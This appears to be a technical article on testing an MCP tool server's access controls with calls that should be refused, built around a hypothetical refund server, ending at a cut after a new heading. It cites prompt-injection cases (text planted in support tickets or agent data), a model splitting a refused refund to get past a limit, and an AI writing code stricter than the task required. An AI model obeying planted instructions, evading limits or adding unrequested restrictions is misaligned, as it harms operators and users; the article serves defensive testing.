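# Testing an AI Tool Server's Controls with Calls That Should Be Refused

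## Tool servers and the controls they are meant to enforce

A tool server is a program that offers functions, or tools, that an AI system can call. A tool might read a file, search a customer database or pay out a refund. A language model by itself only produces text, and a tool server is one way for that text to affect real systems. Tool servers therefore normally have controls, which are rules about who may call which tool, on which records and with what values, together with the code that refuses calls outside those rules.

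The main protocol for such servers is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which AI applications discover and call tools. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) calls it the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. The project's announcement of the current revision, 2026-07-28, put downloads of the protocol's main software kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

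People putting a tool server into service need to know whether its controls work, and they can test this directly by making calls that break the rules. A negative test makes a call that the server should refuse, and passes only if the server refuses it and the call has no effect. An acceptance test determines whether a server may go into use.

### A refund server and its callers

Suppose a company runs a refund server for two online shops, A and B. Staff at the shops talk to an AI assistant, which calls the server's three tools.

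| Tool | What it does | Scope required | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_order` | Looks up an order | `orders:read` | Orders of the caller's own shop |
| `issue_refund` | Pays money back on an order | `refunds:write` | Orders of the caller's own shop; 0.01 to 200.00 per refund; never more in total than the order was worth |
| `export_customers` | Exports the customer list of the shop whose identifier the caller supplies | `customers:export` | The caller's own shop |

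The limit on the total includes earlier refunds. For an order worth 120.00, the server can refund 80.00 and then 40.00, but after that it must refuse even 0.01.

A scope is a named permission, such as `orders:read`. Scopes are carried in an access token, a credential that also records its issuer, its expiry time and its audience, which is the server it is valid for. Under the *Authorization* section of the Model Context Protocol specification, a separate authorization server issues the token, usually after the user has logged in and agreed. The client software then sends the token with every request, and the tool server checks it.

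A token's audience matters because a company may run dozens of services that all trust the same authorization server. Without an audience, a token an employee obtained for the lunch-ordering service would also work on the refund server. In the Model Context Protocol tutorial on the subject, developers put the server's address in the token so that the server can check whether the token was meant for it.

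Six callers send requests to the refund server, where a caller is the identity on whose behalf a call is made. One sends no token, one sends an expired token, and one sends a token for another server. The other three work for shop A and hold valid tokens: a reader with `orders:read`, a support agent with `orders:read` and `refunds:write`, and an administrator with both of those scopes and `customers:export`. None of the three may access shop B's records. Scopes can't express that restriction because they specify a kind of action, not whose data it applies to. The server has to determine the caller's shop from the identity behind the token and compare it with the shop in the request.

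### The path of a tool call

The application in which the user works, such as a chat assistant or a code editor, is the host. As Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out, the host creates one client for each server it uses, and the client handles all messages to and from that server. The client begins by asking the server for its tools, with a request named `tools/list`. For each tool it receives a name, a description and an input schema, which is a machine-readable description of the arguments that the tool accepts. The input schema for `issue_refund` might look like this:

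```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string" },
    "amount": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0.01, "maximum": 200.00 }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The last line rules out any argument that the schema does not name. The host passes the list of tools to the language model along with the conversation. When a support agent at shop A types that order A-1001 arrived broken and the customer should get 40.00 back, the model picks a tool on the strength of its name, description and schema, as Kearns (2026), in *MCP in production*, explains for the Agentic AI Foundation, and fills in the arguments. The client turns this choice into a `tools/call` request and sends it to the server:

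```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: refunds.example.com
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1001", "amount": 40.00 },
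    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The lines above the blank line are HTTP headers, and the `Authorization` line holds the token. The body below is a message in JSON-RPC, a simple format for calling a named function in another program.

The server should check that the token is valid and contains `refunds:write`, that the arguments fit the schema, that order A-1001 belongs to shop A, and that 40.00 plus all earlier refunds on the order does not exceed the order's value. If every check passes, the server calls the payment service to issue the refund and returns a result. The client passes the result to the model, which writes a reply to the support agent confirming that the refund has gone through.

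A refusal returns by the same route, and the model often reads it. Under *Tools*, the part of the Model Context Protocol specification on tool calls, clients should pass errors about the arguments to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. A model that is refused 250.00 may well ask for 200.00 and then 50.00, with no ill intent, to finish the task. The limit on the total exists partly to catch requests split in this way.

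The server has to repeat its checks on every request because the 2026-07-28 revision abolished sessions. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids servers to infer the client's identity from earlier messages on the same connection. A client may also state its name and version in a request, but the protocol does not verify them, so a server should not base security decisions on them. Because each request stands alone, a tester can run a complete test with one message and one token.

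### Where a call can be stopped

A bad call on this path can be stopped at the model, the client, a gateway in front of the server, the server itself, or the database or payment service behind it. These points differ in how easily a call gets past them and how much information they have for checking it.

The model may decline to make the call because its training or instructions discourage it. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group under the standards body OASIS, warns developers against relying on this. It lists overreliance on the model as a distinct threat, in which developers write overly permissive tools on the assumption that the model will use them properly, and it describes such safeguards as "not ironclad". Hidden instructions in a document or an email can manipulate a capable model, a model can misjudge, and someone can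 swap it for a weaker one. The request above also doesn't have to come from a model, since anyone with a valid token can type it at a command line and send it.

The client can ask the user to confirm a tool call. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny one and that applications show a prompt before operations go ahead. But most hosts let users switch the prompt off, according to the Coalition for Secure AI, and users who see too many prompts start approving them without reading them. An organisation can lock the setting, though that helps only with calls that come through the locked application.

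A gateway is a program between clients and servers that forwards requests and can block some of them. Since the 2026-07-28 revision, the method and tool name appear in the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers, so a gateway can refuse every call to `export_customers` without reading the message body. A caller might write `find_order` in the header and `issue_refund` in the body, so Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires servers that process the body to reject any request whose headers and body don't match. The gateway's protection therefore depends on a check in the server. Headers also contain little information about arguments. A server may have clients copy selected arguments into headers, but the specification excludes arguments of the JSON type `number`, such as the refund amount in the schema above, so a gateway that reads only headers cannot enforce the limit of 200.00.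 Some products inspect whole MCP messages, but in May 2026 the NSA considered them limited and still maturing.

The database and the payment service at the far end have their own access rules, but a tool server usually calls them with its own credentials on behalf of many callers. Security engineers call such a server a confused deputy, meaning a trusted intermediary that others can induce to misuse its authority. When the refund server requests one of shop B's orders, the database receives a request from a server that is authorized to access shop B's orders. It cannot detect that a reader at shop A triggered the request. Broad credentials make the problem worse. The Coalition for Secure AI cites a demonstration against Supabase, a database platform, in which text planted in a support ticket could lead AI coding tools to expose private tables through an MCP server with direct database access.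 The NSA reports that users of GitHub's MCP server granted blanket access to all their repositories, and that malicious or compromised tools could copy private content into public ones.

That leaves the server's own checks. The server receives the token, the tool name and the full arguments, and it can look up the order, the shop and the earlier refunds. No other point on the path normally has all of this at once. Every call to the tool also passes through the server, whether the call began with a well-behaved assistant, a manipulated one or a person with a script. Kearns concludes that the server side must check ownership against the caller's identity on every call, rather than rely on the calling agent to behave well. An order number in a request identifies the order but doesn't prove that the caller has a right to it.

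Servers also have limited information, because MCP by design keeps the full conversation with the host and gives servers only what they need. The refund server can establish that a support agent at shop A may refund 40.00 on order A-1001, but not that the customer's parcel arrived broken or that the agent asked for the refund. Those two checks depend on the model, the user and the confirmation prompt.

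### Local and remote servers

The refund server is remote, meaning it runs on its own machine, receives requests over HTTP and serves many clients. Other tool servers run on the user's own computer. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the examples of a local filesystem server, which Claude Desktop launches on the same machine, and a remote server from the error-monitoring company Sentry, which runs on Sentry's platform.

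A local server usually communicates through stdio, the standard input and output streams that an operating system gives to every program. Under Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client launches the server as a subprocess, writes one message per line to its input and reads the replies from its output. The messages have no HTTP headers, so the client can't send a token in an `Authorization` header, and a gateway that reads headers has nothing to act on. The server instead takes its credentials from its environment, typically from variables it receives at launch.

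This changes what "caller" means. A remote server can receive calls from all six callers of the refund server within a second, each with a different token or none. A local server normally has one caller, fixed when it starts, so a tester has to restart it with other credentials to see how it treats another. The risks also differ. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, a stdio server typically runs with the same privileges as the user. If a file-reading tool should stay within one folder, the operating system will not enforce that limit by default, because the user is allowed to read other folders too. Only the tool's own path check enforces it, unless the server also runs in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach.

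Some local servers use HTTP rather than stdio, which can expose them to DNS rebinding. In this attack, a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send requests to programs on the visitor's machine. The specification therefore requires every HTTP server to check the `Origin` header, which identifies the website behind a browser request, and recommends that local servers accept connections only from the same computer.

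### What the specification requires and what it leaves open

The MCP specification uses MUST for requirements, SHOULD for strong recommendations and MAY for free choices. For tool calls, servers MUST validate all tool inputs, implement proper access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. The rules on tokens are much looser, and authorization as a whole is OPTIONAL. HTTP servers that support it SHOULD follow the specification's framework, stdio servers SHOULD NOT, and clients and servers MAY agree on a scheme of their own.

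The two rules are compatible because access control does not always need tokens. A public weather server, for example, does not need to tell its callers apart. A refund server does, and the official tutorial calls authorization "strongly recommended" when a server handles user-specific data or an organisation needs to know who did what. Because this is only a recommendation, someone could still launch a refund server without authorization, and that server could still exchange well-formed MCP messages.

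The specification does not define "proper" either. It gives detailed rules for tokens, which a developer can meet with well-tested libraries, as the tutorial advises. It has no rule that a support agent at shop A must not refund an order from shop B, or that total refunds must stay within a limit. It could hardly have such rules, since they depend on the company's business. An input schema can require an amount between 0.01 and 200.00, but it cannot add up earlier refunds, because those are in the database. Even the range is enforced only if code on the server checks the arguments against the schema. Somebody has to write each of these checks for each tool, and can forget one.

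The NSA found that many implementations omit authentication entirely, and that those which include it often do not distinguish between roles, such as callers who may read and callers who may delete. Its guidance dates from May 2026, two months before the current revision of the protocol, which tightened several steps in how clients obtain tokens. But the revision kept authorization optional and left the checks inside each tool to the developer, so security still depends, as the NSA put it, on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees".

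Missing checks of this kind are hard to notice in ordinary use. A refund server without its shop check would work correctly until someone at shop A asked for one of shop B's orders. In May 2025 Asana, a maker of work-management software, had a similar flaw in its MCP server that let data cross between customer organisations. It affected up to 1,000 enterprises, according to the Coalition for Secure AI.

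## Working out which calls should be refused

Before sending a call, a tester has to decide whether the server should refuse it. Software testers call this the oracle problem. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that someone must determine the expected output for every test input, however the inputs were produced. For a tool server, the expected output is "allow" or "refuse". Testers record these answers in a permission table, which uses callers, tools, records and argument limits to specify which calls the server should allow and which it must refuse.

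There is no ready-made table of allowed and refused calls for an MCP server. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) contrasts MCP, where each server has its own rules, with Android, where the operating system enforces permissions for every app at fixed points. Someone therefore has to draw up a table for each server by listing the tools, the callers, the records each caller may touch and the limits on the arguments, then marking each combination as allowed or refused.

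### Tools, callers and records

The inventory of tools starts with a `tools/list` request, but one request may not return every tool. The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server to split the list into pages and to show each caller only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. A reader at shop A might see only `find_order`, so a tester who took the inventory only as a reader would not know to call `export_customers`. The tester should therefore fetch every page of the list as each of the six callers. One pass per caller is enough for a given version of the server because lists no longer vary between connections, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026).

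Even the combined lists can miss a tool, because a developer may have hidden one from every caller or left in a debugging tool that anyone who knows its name can still call. The tester needs a second inventory from the server's owner, taken from the source code or configuration, to compare with the first. A tool that is missing from a caller's list still gets an entry for that caller, since hiding a tool's name doesn't stop anyone from sending it. The tester also shouldn't skip a tool because its definition describes it as read-only. Under the specification, clients are not to trust such annotations unless they trust the server, and someone testing the server can't assume it is trustworthy.

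The callers should differ in ways that affect which calls the server should allow. Two support agents at shop A with the same scopes count as one caller, because no rule distinguishes them. If agents could refund only the orders assigned to them, the tester would need both. Each caller also needs separate credentials so that the test can catch servers that don't distinguish between callers. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* describes many servers that authorize once and then store the result by server and resource, but not by caller. Such a server might authorize an administrator and then give a reader the same access.

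Records are easy to leave out of the table. OWASP's *Test Role Definitions*, part of the software security nonprofit's testing guide, gives an example in which an administrator, manager, staff member and customer may all read customer records. But the manager may read only those of one business unit, the staff member only those of assigned customers, and the customer only their own. A table listing only roles and actions would give all four the same entry.

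On the refund server, each record belongs to either the caller's shop or the other shop. For the tests, suppose shop A has order A-1001, worth 120.00, and order A-1002, worth 500.00, on which it has already refunded 200.00. Shop B has order B-2001, worth 120.00. On other servers, the records include things the server creates. Because MCP has no sessions, a server that keeps a shopping basket between calls returns an identifier, or handle, which the client sends back later. Under the specification, a handle is a name that gives no right of access on servers that authenticate callers, so another caller's basket belongs in the table too.

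### Limits on the arguments

The refund server should accept 20,000 amounts, from 0.01 to 200.00, and refuse all others. Testers group the possible values into equivalence classes, whose members the server should treat alike, and test one or two values from each. NIST advises drawing the classes from the specification rather than picking evenly spaced values, which can miss the points where the rules change. The refund rules give four classes: numbers below 0.01, numbers from 0.01 to 200.00, numbers above 200.00, and anything that is not a number.

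Programmers make many of their mistakes at the edges of these classes, so testers also choose boundary values. In NIST's example, a cash machine should allow withdrawals of up to $300, but the programmer writes `amount < 300` instead of `amount <= 300`. A test with exactly 300 reveals the mistake, but a test with 305 does not. Testers usually try each boundary and the values one smallest step on either side of it. For the refund server, these are 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, 199.99, 200.00 and 200.01. The list below leaves out 0.02 and 199.99 because an ordinary refund of 40.00 already represents the middle of the range.

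The cash-machine mistake makes the software refuse something it should allow, so a list of only forbidden calls would miss it. Each refused boundary amount therefore has a permitted counterpart: 0.01 for 0.00, and 200.00 for 200.01. A paired allowed call is a permitted call that differs from a negative test in one respect. Its success shows that the server was working and that this difference caused the refusal.

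Values in the same class can expose different mistakes. Both 0.00 and -5.00 are too small, but code that only checks for zero would refuse 0.00 and accept -5.00, so the list includes both. A negative refund might charge the customer, or it might lower the recorded total and allow a later refund that the server should have refused. For the class of non-numbers, the text `"40.00"` is a better test than `"abc"` because lenient code may convert it to a number and pay the refund.

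The fifth bad set of arguments is an otherwise normal refund with a field that the schema does not declare, such as `"override_limit": true`. Without the line `"additionalProperties": false`, the schema would accept any extra field, and the owner would have to decide how the server should handle it.

### The table for the refund server

In the table below, each row is a call and each column is a caller. The support agent makes the calls in the last eight rows from top to bottom, all on order A-1002. A dash marks a call that the tester leaves out.

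| Call | No token | Expired token | Token for another server | Reader | Support agent | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `find_order`, A-1001 | refuse | refuse | refuse | allow | allow | allow |
| `issue_refund`, A-1001, 40.00 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | allow | allow |
| `export_customers`, shop A | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | allow |
| `find_order`, B-2001 | – | – | – | refuse | refuse | refuse |
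| `issue_refund`, B-2001, 40.00 | – | – | – | – | refuse | refuse |
| `export_customers`, shop B | – | – | – | – | – | refuse |
| `issue_refund`, 0.00 | – | – | – | – | refuse | – |
| `issue_refund`, -5.00 | – | – | – | – | refuse | – |
| `issue_refund`, `"40.00"` as text | – | – | – | – | refuse | – |
| `issue_refund`, 40.00 and an undeclared field | – | – | – | – | refuse | – |
| `issue_refund`, 0.01 | – | – | – | – | allow | – |
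| `issue_refund`, 200.01 | – | – | – | – | refuse | – |
| `issue_refund`, 200.00 (second refund of this size) | – | – | – | – | allow | – |
| `issue_refund`, 200.00 (third refund of this size) | – | – | – | – | refuse | – |

The top three rows cover 18 combinations of three tools and six callers. The server should allow 6 of these and refuse 12. Repeating the 6 allowed calls against shop B adds 6 refusals, and the five bad sets of arguments add 5. The last row adds 1, because a third refund of 200.00 would take the total above the order's value of 500.00, bringing the count to 24 refusals. The 6 allowed calls in the top rows and the two permitted boundary amounts, 0.01 and 200.00, make 8 paired allowed calls.

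The last two rows contain the same call by the same caller and differ only in the earlier refunds. Elsewhere the correct response depends on the caller, so the server should allow a refund of 40.00 on A-1001 for two callers and refuse it for four. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) uses this idea to evaluate guardrails, which are filters that screen an AI system's actions. Each of its 50 scenarios has four authorization contexts, so a guardrail that looked only at the operation could not tell the contexts apart.

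In nine of the 24 refusals, the caller has no valid credentials. The other 15 calls carry a valid token, so a server that only checks tokens would let them through. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) has a category for servers that authenticate a caller and then run a tool without checking the caller's permissions, and it gives an example from the open-source project basic-memory.

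The shop B rows have dashes where a call would break two rules at once. For example, if a call with no token asks for one of shop B's orders, a refusal would not show whether the server compares shops, because the missing token is reason enough to refuse. NIST's *Verification & Test Methods for Access Control Policies/Models* applies the same logic to a policy that grants access if conditions a, b and c all hold, or if d and e both hold. If a programmer forgets condition a, the server gives the wrong answer only when a is false, b and c are true, and d and e are not both true.

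On the refund server, a missing shop check shows only when a call names another shop's order but has a valid token, the right scope and a permitted amount. Likewise, the expired token and the token for another server should carry all the administrator's scopes, so that nothing else is wrong with them. The call for 200.01 comes before the second refund of 200.00, when nearly 300.00 is still refundable, so that the limit on the total cannot cause the refusal.

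### Default deny and missing rules

No table can list every possible call, because developers may later add tools and the company may create new roles. The usual solution is default deny, under which the server refuses every call that no rule allows. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* points out that when no rule matches a request, an application must still either permit or deny it.

Default deny, which engineers also call fail-safe defaults, goes back to the 1960s. The main argument for it is that mistakes are easier to notice. If developers forget an entry in a list of what callers may do, someone can't do their job and soon complains, whereas a missing entry in a list of forbidden calls lets the call succeed, perhaps without anyone noticing. NIST gives an example of a policy that denies one named case and ends with "otherwise grant", which gives access to a case the policy's writer had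 not considered. The fix is to write out every grant and end with a denial.

Under default deny, calls that no rule mentions should also be refused. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes an admission check for MCP with an allowlist of two tools. The check denied all 31 of the researchers' attempts to get round the list, with no writes to the network, and admitted only the two exact names. Other hostile inputs exposed a weakness in how an earlier version tied approval to a server's host, which the researchers then fixed. A test suite that only confirmed expected refusals might have missed that weakness.

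However, the tester can't learn from default deny what the owner would have wanted. The refund server may never pay back more than an order was worth, but if a customer never paid for a 120.00 order, a refund of 120.00 would still be within every limit in the rules. The company would then pay out money it never received. The schema also accepts an amount of 40.005, and no rule covers fractions of a cent. If nobody at the company can say whether the server should allow such a call, the missing rule is a finding. The tester can't mark the call as passed or failed, so they record the question and the name of the person who has to answer it. The server should refuse the call until that person answers.

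OWASP's *V8*, the authorization chapter of its application security standard, treats documented rules as essential, partly because they give developers, administrators and testers clear requirements to act on. NIST distinguishes gaps, where a policy neither accepts nor denies a request, from conflicts, where it does both. The refund company would have a conflict if its staff handbook promised a single full refund for any parcel lost in the post, because a lost order worth 300.00 would then require a payment that the 200.00 limit forbids.

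A language model can help find these questions. *Sketch-based Access Control* (2026) uses a model to break each access policy into factors that a tester can vary. For these factors, the model proposes the policy's own value and others just inside, just outside and clearly outside its limits. It also lists conditions that the policy doesn't address and terms that are vague. One example is whether "maintenance staff" includes substitutes. Whoever is responsible for the policy, not the model, has to answer such questions.

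### Too many combinations

The refund table leaves out most of the possible combinations. The size of the full table is

```text
N = C × (R₁ × V₁ + R₂ × V₂ + … + Rₖ × Vₖ)
```

Here C is the number of callers and k the number of tools. For each tool, R is the number of groups of records, and V is the number of combinations of test values for its other arguments and conditions. The refund server has 6 callers and 2 groups of records. For `find_order` and `export_customers`, V is 1. For `issue_refund`, there are 7 amounts, including the text value. Each is tested with and without an undeclared field, on an order with no refunds and on one with 400.00 of its 500.00 already refunded, so V is 7 × 2 × 2 = 28. The full table has 6 × (2 + 56 + 2) = 360 rows, and the server should allow only 14 of these calls.

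A script could easily send 360 calls, but each new argument multiplies the number. Forty tools like `issue_refund` would need 6 × 40 × 56 = 13,440 rows. The tester would also have to prepare the orders and refund histories that those rows depend on.

One common way to cut the number of tests is pairwise selection, in which the tester picks a small set of tests so that every pair of values occurs together at least once. NIST illustrates it with a program that decides whether someone may enter, based on the time, the day and three yes-or-no facts about the person. Eight times, seven days and the three facts give 448 combinations, and 56 tests cover all pairs. The reduction is greater for larger problems, and 29 tests cover all pairs for a phone platform with 172,800 possible configurations. The method can also cover all triples or larger groups, with the number of tests growing roughly as vᵗ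 log n, where v is the number of values per parameter, t the size of the groups and n the number of parameters. NIST therefore advises using at most 8 or 10 values per parameter.

The argument for pairwise selection is based on data about past failures. In a web server described in LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, roughly 40 percent of failures came from a single parameter value, another 30 percent from two parameters together, and almost 90 percent in total from three or fewer. NIST (2016) found that no known failure had involved more than six parameters.

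Missing access checks fit this pattern badly, because a call exposes a missing check only if everything else in the call is right. For `issue_refund` alone there are 336 combinations of values, and 42 calls can cover every pair. Those calls would include one by a support agent for one of shop B's orders, and one for 40.00 on one of shop B's orders, but they might not include a call that has both and no other fault. If the support agent's call also contained the undeclared field, a server that lacked the shop check would still refuse it, and the test would miss the mistake.

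Testers can better find the calls that should be refused by starting from allowed calls and breaking one rule at a time. For `issue_refund`, this gives 12 calls to refuse and 4 to allow instead of 336 combinations, and each new rule adds a few calls instead of multiplying the total. Pairwise selection still suits details that should not affect the answer, such as the client's version or the language of its requests. The tester can vary these details freely in one allowed call or one forbidden call and expect the same answer each time.

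Breaking one rule at a time can miss some faults. The refund table includes bad amounts only in calls by a support agent, so if a developer had let administrators skip the limit of 200.00, none of the 24 refusals would reveal it. The tester should use any extra calls where a wrong "allow" would do most harm. For this server, a call for 200.01 by the administrator is a good candidate.

When a server has too many tools to test fully, testers can also use possible harm to choose which tests to keep. A wrongly allowed `export_customers` call irreversibly exposes the whole customer list. A wrongly allowed `find_order` call reveals one order, though a caller could repeat it with other order numbers. Tools that move money or delete or export data should get every row, and a tester can sample the rest. If all tools pass through one function that checks tokens, testing expired tokens on a few of them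 may be enough, provided someone has confirmed in the code that every tool uses that function. OWASP warns that a single missed check can expose data.

### Where the expected answers come from

If the developer of the refund server types 2000.00 as the maximum in the input schema, a program that generates tests from the schema will send 2000.01, receive a refusal and report a pass. A tester who works from the company's rule will send 200.01 and find the mistake. A list derived from the server's code has the same weakness. A list built from the faulty cash-machine program would include a withdrawal of exactly $300 among the requests to refuse. The schema of `issue_refund` also contains nothing about scopes, shops or earlier refunds, so it could supply only five of the 24 refusals, the ones with bad arguments.

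The expected answers should come from the owner, meaning whoever at the company is responsible for refunds and customer data. OWASP recommends deciding the authorization requirements before checking whether a library or framework can meet them. Under OWASP's testing guide, the tester validates the application's permission table if it has one. Otherwise, the tester draws one up and compares it with the policy the owner wants. The comparison is essential because a table made by watching the server would only describe what the server does.

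A generated list is still useful alongside the owner's because it may contain tools or arguments that the owner forgot. Any disagreement between the two lists points to a mistake in one of them. Programmers can also write the rules into the program as assertions, statements that the program checks as it runs. NIST reports that testers of smart cards used assertions to judge test results and could find 80 to 90 percent of errors. Assertions for access rules also need to come from the owner's intent, or they will repeat the programmer's misunderstanding.

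A table based on the owner's intent takes work and goes out of date. OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* attributes most authorization problems to new releases that add or change features without anyone working out the effect on permissions. It recommends keeping the table in a file that both people and programs can read, and running the tests from that file for every release. Its sample application has four services and three roles, which give nine allowed combinations and three forbidden ones. In the sample output, all three forbidden calls succeed.

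A script can use the same file to catch new tools on an MCP server. For each release, it compares the owner's inventory and the `tools/list` results with the table, and marks every call to a tool missing from the table "refuse" until the owner decides otherwise. A person has to check for privilege creep, in which users gradually gain permissions beyond those in the design, and OWASP advises periodic reviews for it. If the support agents at shop A had gained `customers:export` this way, and someone had updated the table to match, every test would still pass.

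## How these tests differ from functional tests

Most developers would test the refund server's 8 allowed calls anyway. These functional tests check that the software does the job its users need. In a typical test, a support agent refunds 40.00 on order A-1001, and the tester checks that the customer receives 40.00. The 24 negative tests use the same tools and message format, and often the same script, but the tester has to plan them differently and trust their results less readily.

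### What the tester looks for

A functional test produces a result to compare with the expected one, such as an order record or a payment of the right amount. A negative test should produce only a refusal, so the tester also has to check that the call had no other effect. Suppose the refund server pays first and adds up the earlier refunds afterwards. A third refund of 200.00 on order A-1002 would then return an error, but the customer would have the money. The tester can find this only by comparing the order's refund total and the payment service's records before and after the call. With `find_order`, the forbidden effect is disclosure, and the error message itself could disclose data by naming the customer at shop B. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, Liu (2026) had the test tools record every file change and outgoing message in a ledger, then used the ledger instead of the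 server's reported status to decide whether a forbidden write had happened.

The expected answer to a functional test usually follows from what the tool is for. Staff notice when a refund of 40.00 doesn't arrive, whether or not anyone has written the rule down. The expected answer to a negative test depends on the owner's permission table, so the same refusal can be right on one server and wrong on another. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote server applications with and without a set of security requirements. With the requirements, it failed six tasks that it had passed without them, and in four of them the code was stricter than the task required. One application demanded passwords of at least 8 characters when the functional test used `pass1`. Another rejected a request because it contained an unknown field. That refusal would be correct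 on the refund server, where a request with an undeclared field is one of the 24 calls to refuse.

The company can list everything its staff need the server to do, and a functional suite that covers the list is reasonably complete. The calls it should refuse can't all be listed, so one correct refusal is weak evidence that the server will refuse similar calls. *DualGauge* (2025), a benchmark of AI-written code, found that insecure programs typically contained a defence that stopped some hostile inputs and missed others. A refund server that refuses the number -5.00 might still accept the text `"-5.00"`.

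A functional test seldom passes by accident, because the right customer gets the right refund only if most of the system works. A negative test can pass because the tester mistyped the order number, the token expired during the run or the database was down. These are false passes, in which something other than the control under test stopped the call. To guard against them, *Attested Tool-Server Admission* recorded which check denied each of 12 invalid inputs, including one without a signature and one from an expired signer. The expected check denied the input in all 12 cases, and the system admitted two valid inputs.

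### A server without checks and a server that is switched off

Suppose a developer removes every check from the refund server, so that it carries out any request it can read, and the test payment service pays any refund the server requests. The functional suite still passes because all 8 allowed calls work, but all 24 negative tests fail. A caller with no token can export the customer list, and a support agent can refund more than an order was worth.

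Now suppose the checks are back but the server is switched off, and the tester's script counts anything other than a successful result as a refusal. Every connection fails, and the script reports 24 passes out of 24. A better script would treat a failed connection as an error, but it could still report false passes when the server is running. If a mistyped setting makes the server reject every token, the server refuses all 24 calls and none of them has any effect. The script passes all 24, but at least 15 of those passes are false, because those calls carry valid tokens and the server should have refused them for other reasons.

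The table shows what the two suites would report for these servers and for two with smaller faults.

| State of the refund server | Allowed calls that succeed, of 8 | Negative tests marked as passed, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Working correctly | 8 | 24 |
| Every check removed | 8 | 0 |
| Only the shop check missing | 8 | 18 |
| Limit written as `amount < 200` | 7 | 24 |
| Rejects every token | 0 | 24 |
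| Switched off, with the careless script | 0 | 24 |

In the fourth row, the server wrongly refuses the second refund of 200.00 on order A-1002. It then refuses the third, as the permission table requires, and the test passes. But because the second refund never went through, the third would have brought the total to only 400.01 on an order worth 500.00, so the limit on the total did not cause the refusal. A tester who ran only the negative suite would not notice this. A tester who also ran the allowed calls would see the second refund fail and know not to trust the result that follows it.

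Each negative test should be paired with an allowed call that shows the server is working. One allowed call can serve several negative tests. For example, the administrator's refund of 40.00 on A-1001 can be paired with the same call made with an expired token, and also with the administrator's refund on shop B's order. The tester should run each pair close together, since an allowed call that worked an hour ago doesn't show that the server is working now.

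Liu ran 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate workflows against several configurations of an MCP-style system. The configuration with no authorization when tools run completed all 25 workflows but let all 18 attacks succeed. In another configuration, where the operator declined every approval prompt, only 3 attacks succeeded, but only 14 workflows finished. Liu recorded one attack in that configuration, which replayed an earlier approved write, as inconclusive rather than prevented because the operator had also declined the legitimate write it needed. Two configurations with a full set of checks completed every workflow and stopped every attack.

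Liu also made 16 copies of one of the fully checked systems and removed a different mechanism from each. All 25 legitimate workflows still finished on 15 of the copies. One of those 15 no longer compared callers with their permissions, and 6 of the 18 attacks succeeded on it. The attacks exposed only 9 of the 16 removals, and extra calls, each aimed at a single check, exposed 6 more. The remaining removal affected only the audit log.

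Ordinary test suites often resemble the functional half of this experiment. A tutorial on Baeldung, a site for Java developers, builds an MCP tool that looks up exchange rates and throws an error if the caller leaves out the currency. Its tests confirm that the tool appears in the server's list and that a call for British pounds returns a result without an error, but none of them leaves out the currency. They also replace the component that contains the check with a stand-in, so every test would still pass if a developer deleted the check.

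Researchers who study AI-written code often keep functional and security results separate. *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (2026) gives each program a score for function and another for security, because a program can match its interface and still violate the rules on who owns which records. Every program in *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) passed all its functional tests at the start of the study, and the security tests it failed were the targets for repair. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), an AI agent writes one functional and one security test before another agent writes any code, so that neither test can copy the program's mistakes.

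### Why the call must go straight to the server

If a tester asks the AI assistant to refund 250.00 and the model declines, the refund server never receives a call, so its limit of 200.00 goes untested. The tester learns only how the model responded to that wording on that day.

Client software can interfere less visibly. A client library might check arguments against the input schema and reject 200.01 before the call reaches the server. It might refuse to call `export_customers` for a reader because the tool isn't in the reader's list. Or it might convert the text `"40.00"` to a number, so that the server correctly pays an ordinary refund and the tester records a fault that doesn't exist.

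The tester should therefore write the HTTP request directly, with a script or a command-line tool, and save an exact copy of it. For a local server, the script launches the program and writes the message to its input. A matching line in the server's log shows that the request arrived. If a gateway normally stands in front of the server, the tester can send the calls through it as well, but a refusal by the gateway doesn't show whether the server would have refused them. Anyone who finds a route around the gateway faces only the server's own checks.

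Liu's tests with live models show how a control can go untested. Liu used 24 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, travel, banking and messaging services, and planted hostile instructions in the data that the models read. The instructions reached OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in 141 of 144 sessions, but it never attempted a forbidden call. A control's success rate is the number of forbidden calls blocked divided by the number attempted, so Liu reports the rate here, zero divided by zero, as undefined. Counting only successful attacks would have given a perfect score.

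### Direct calls and red-teaming through an agent

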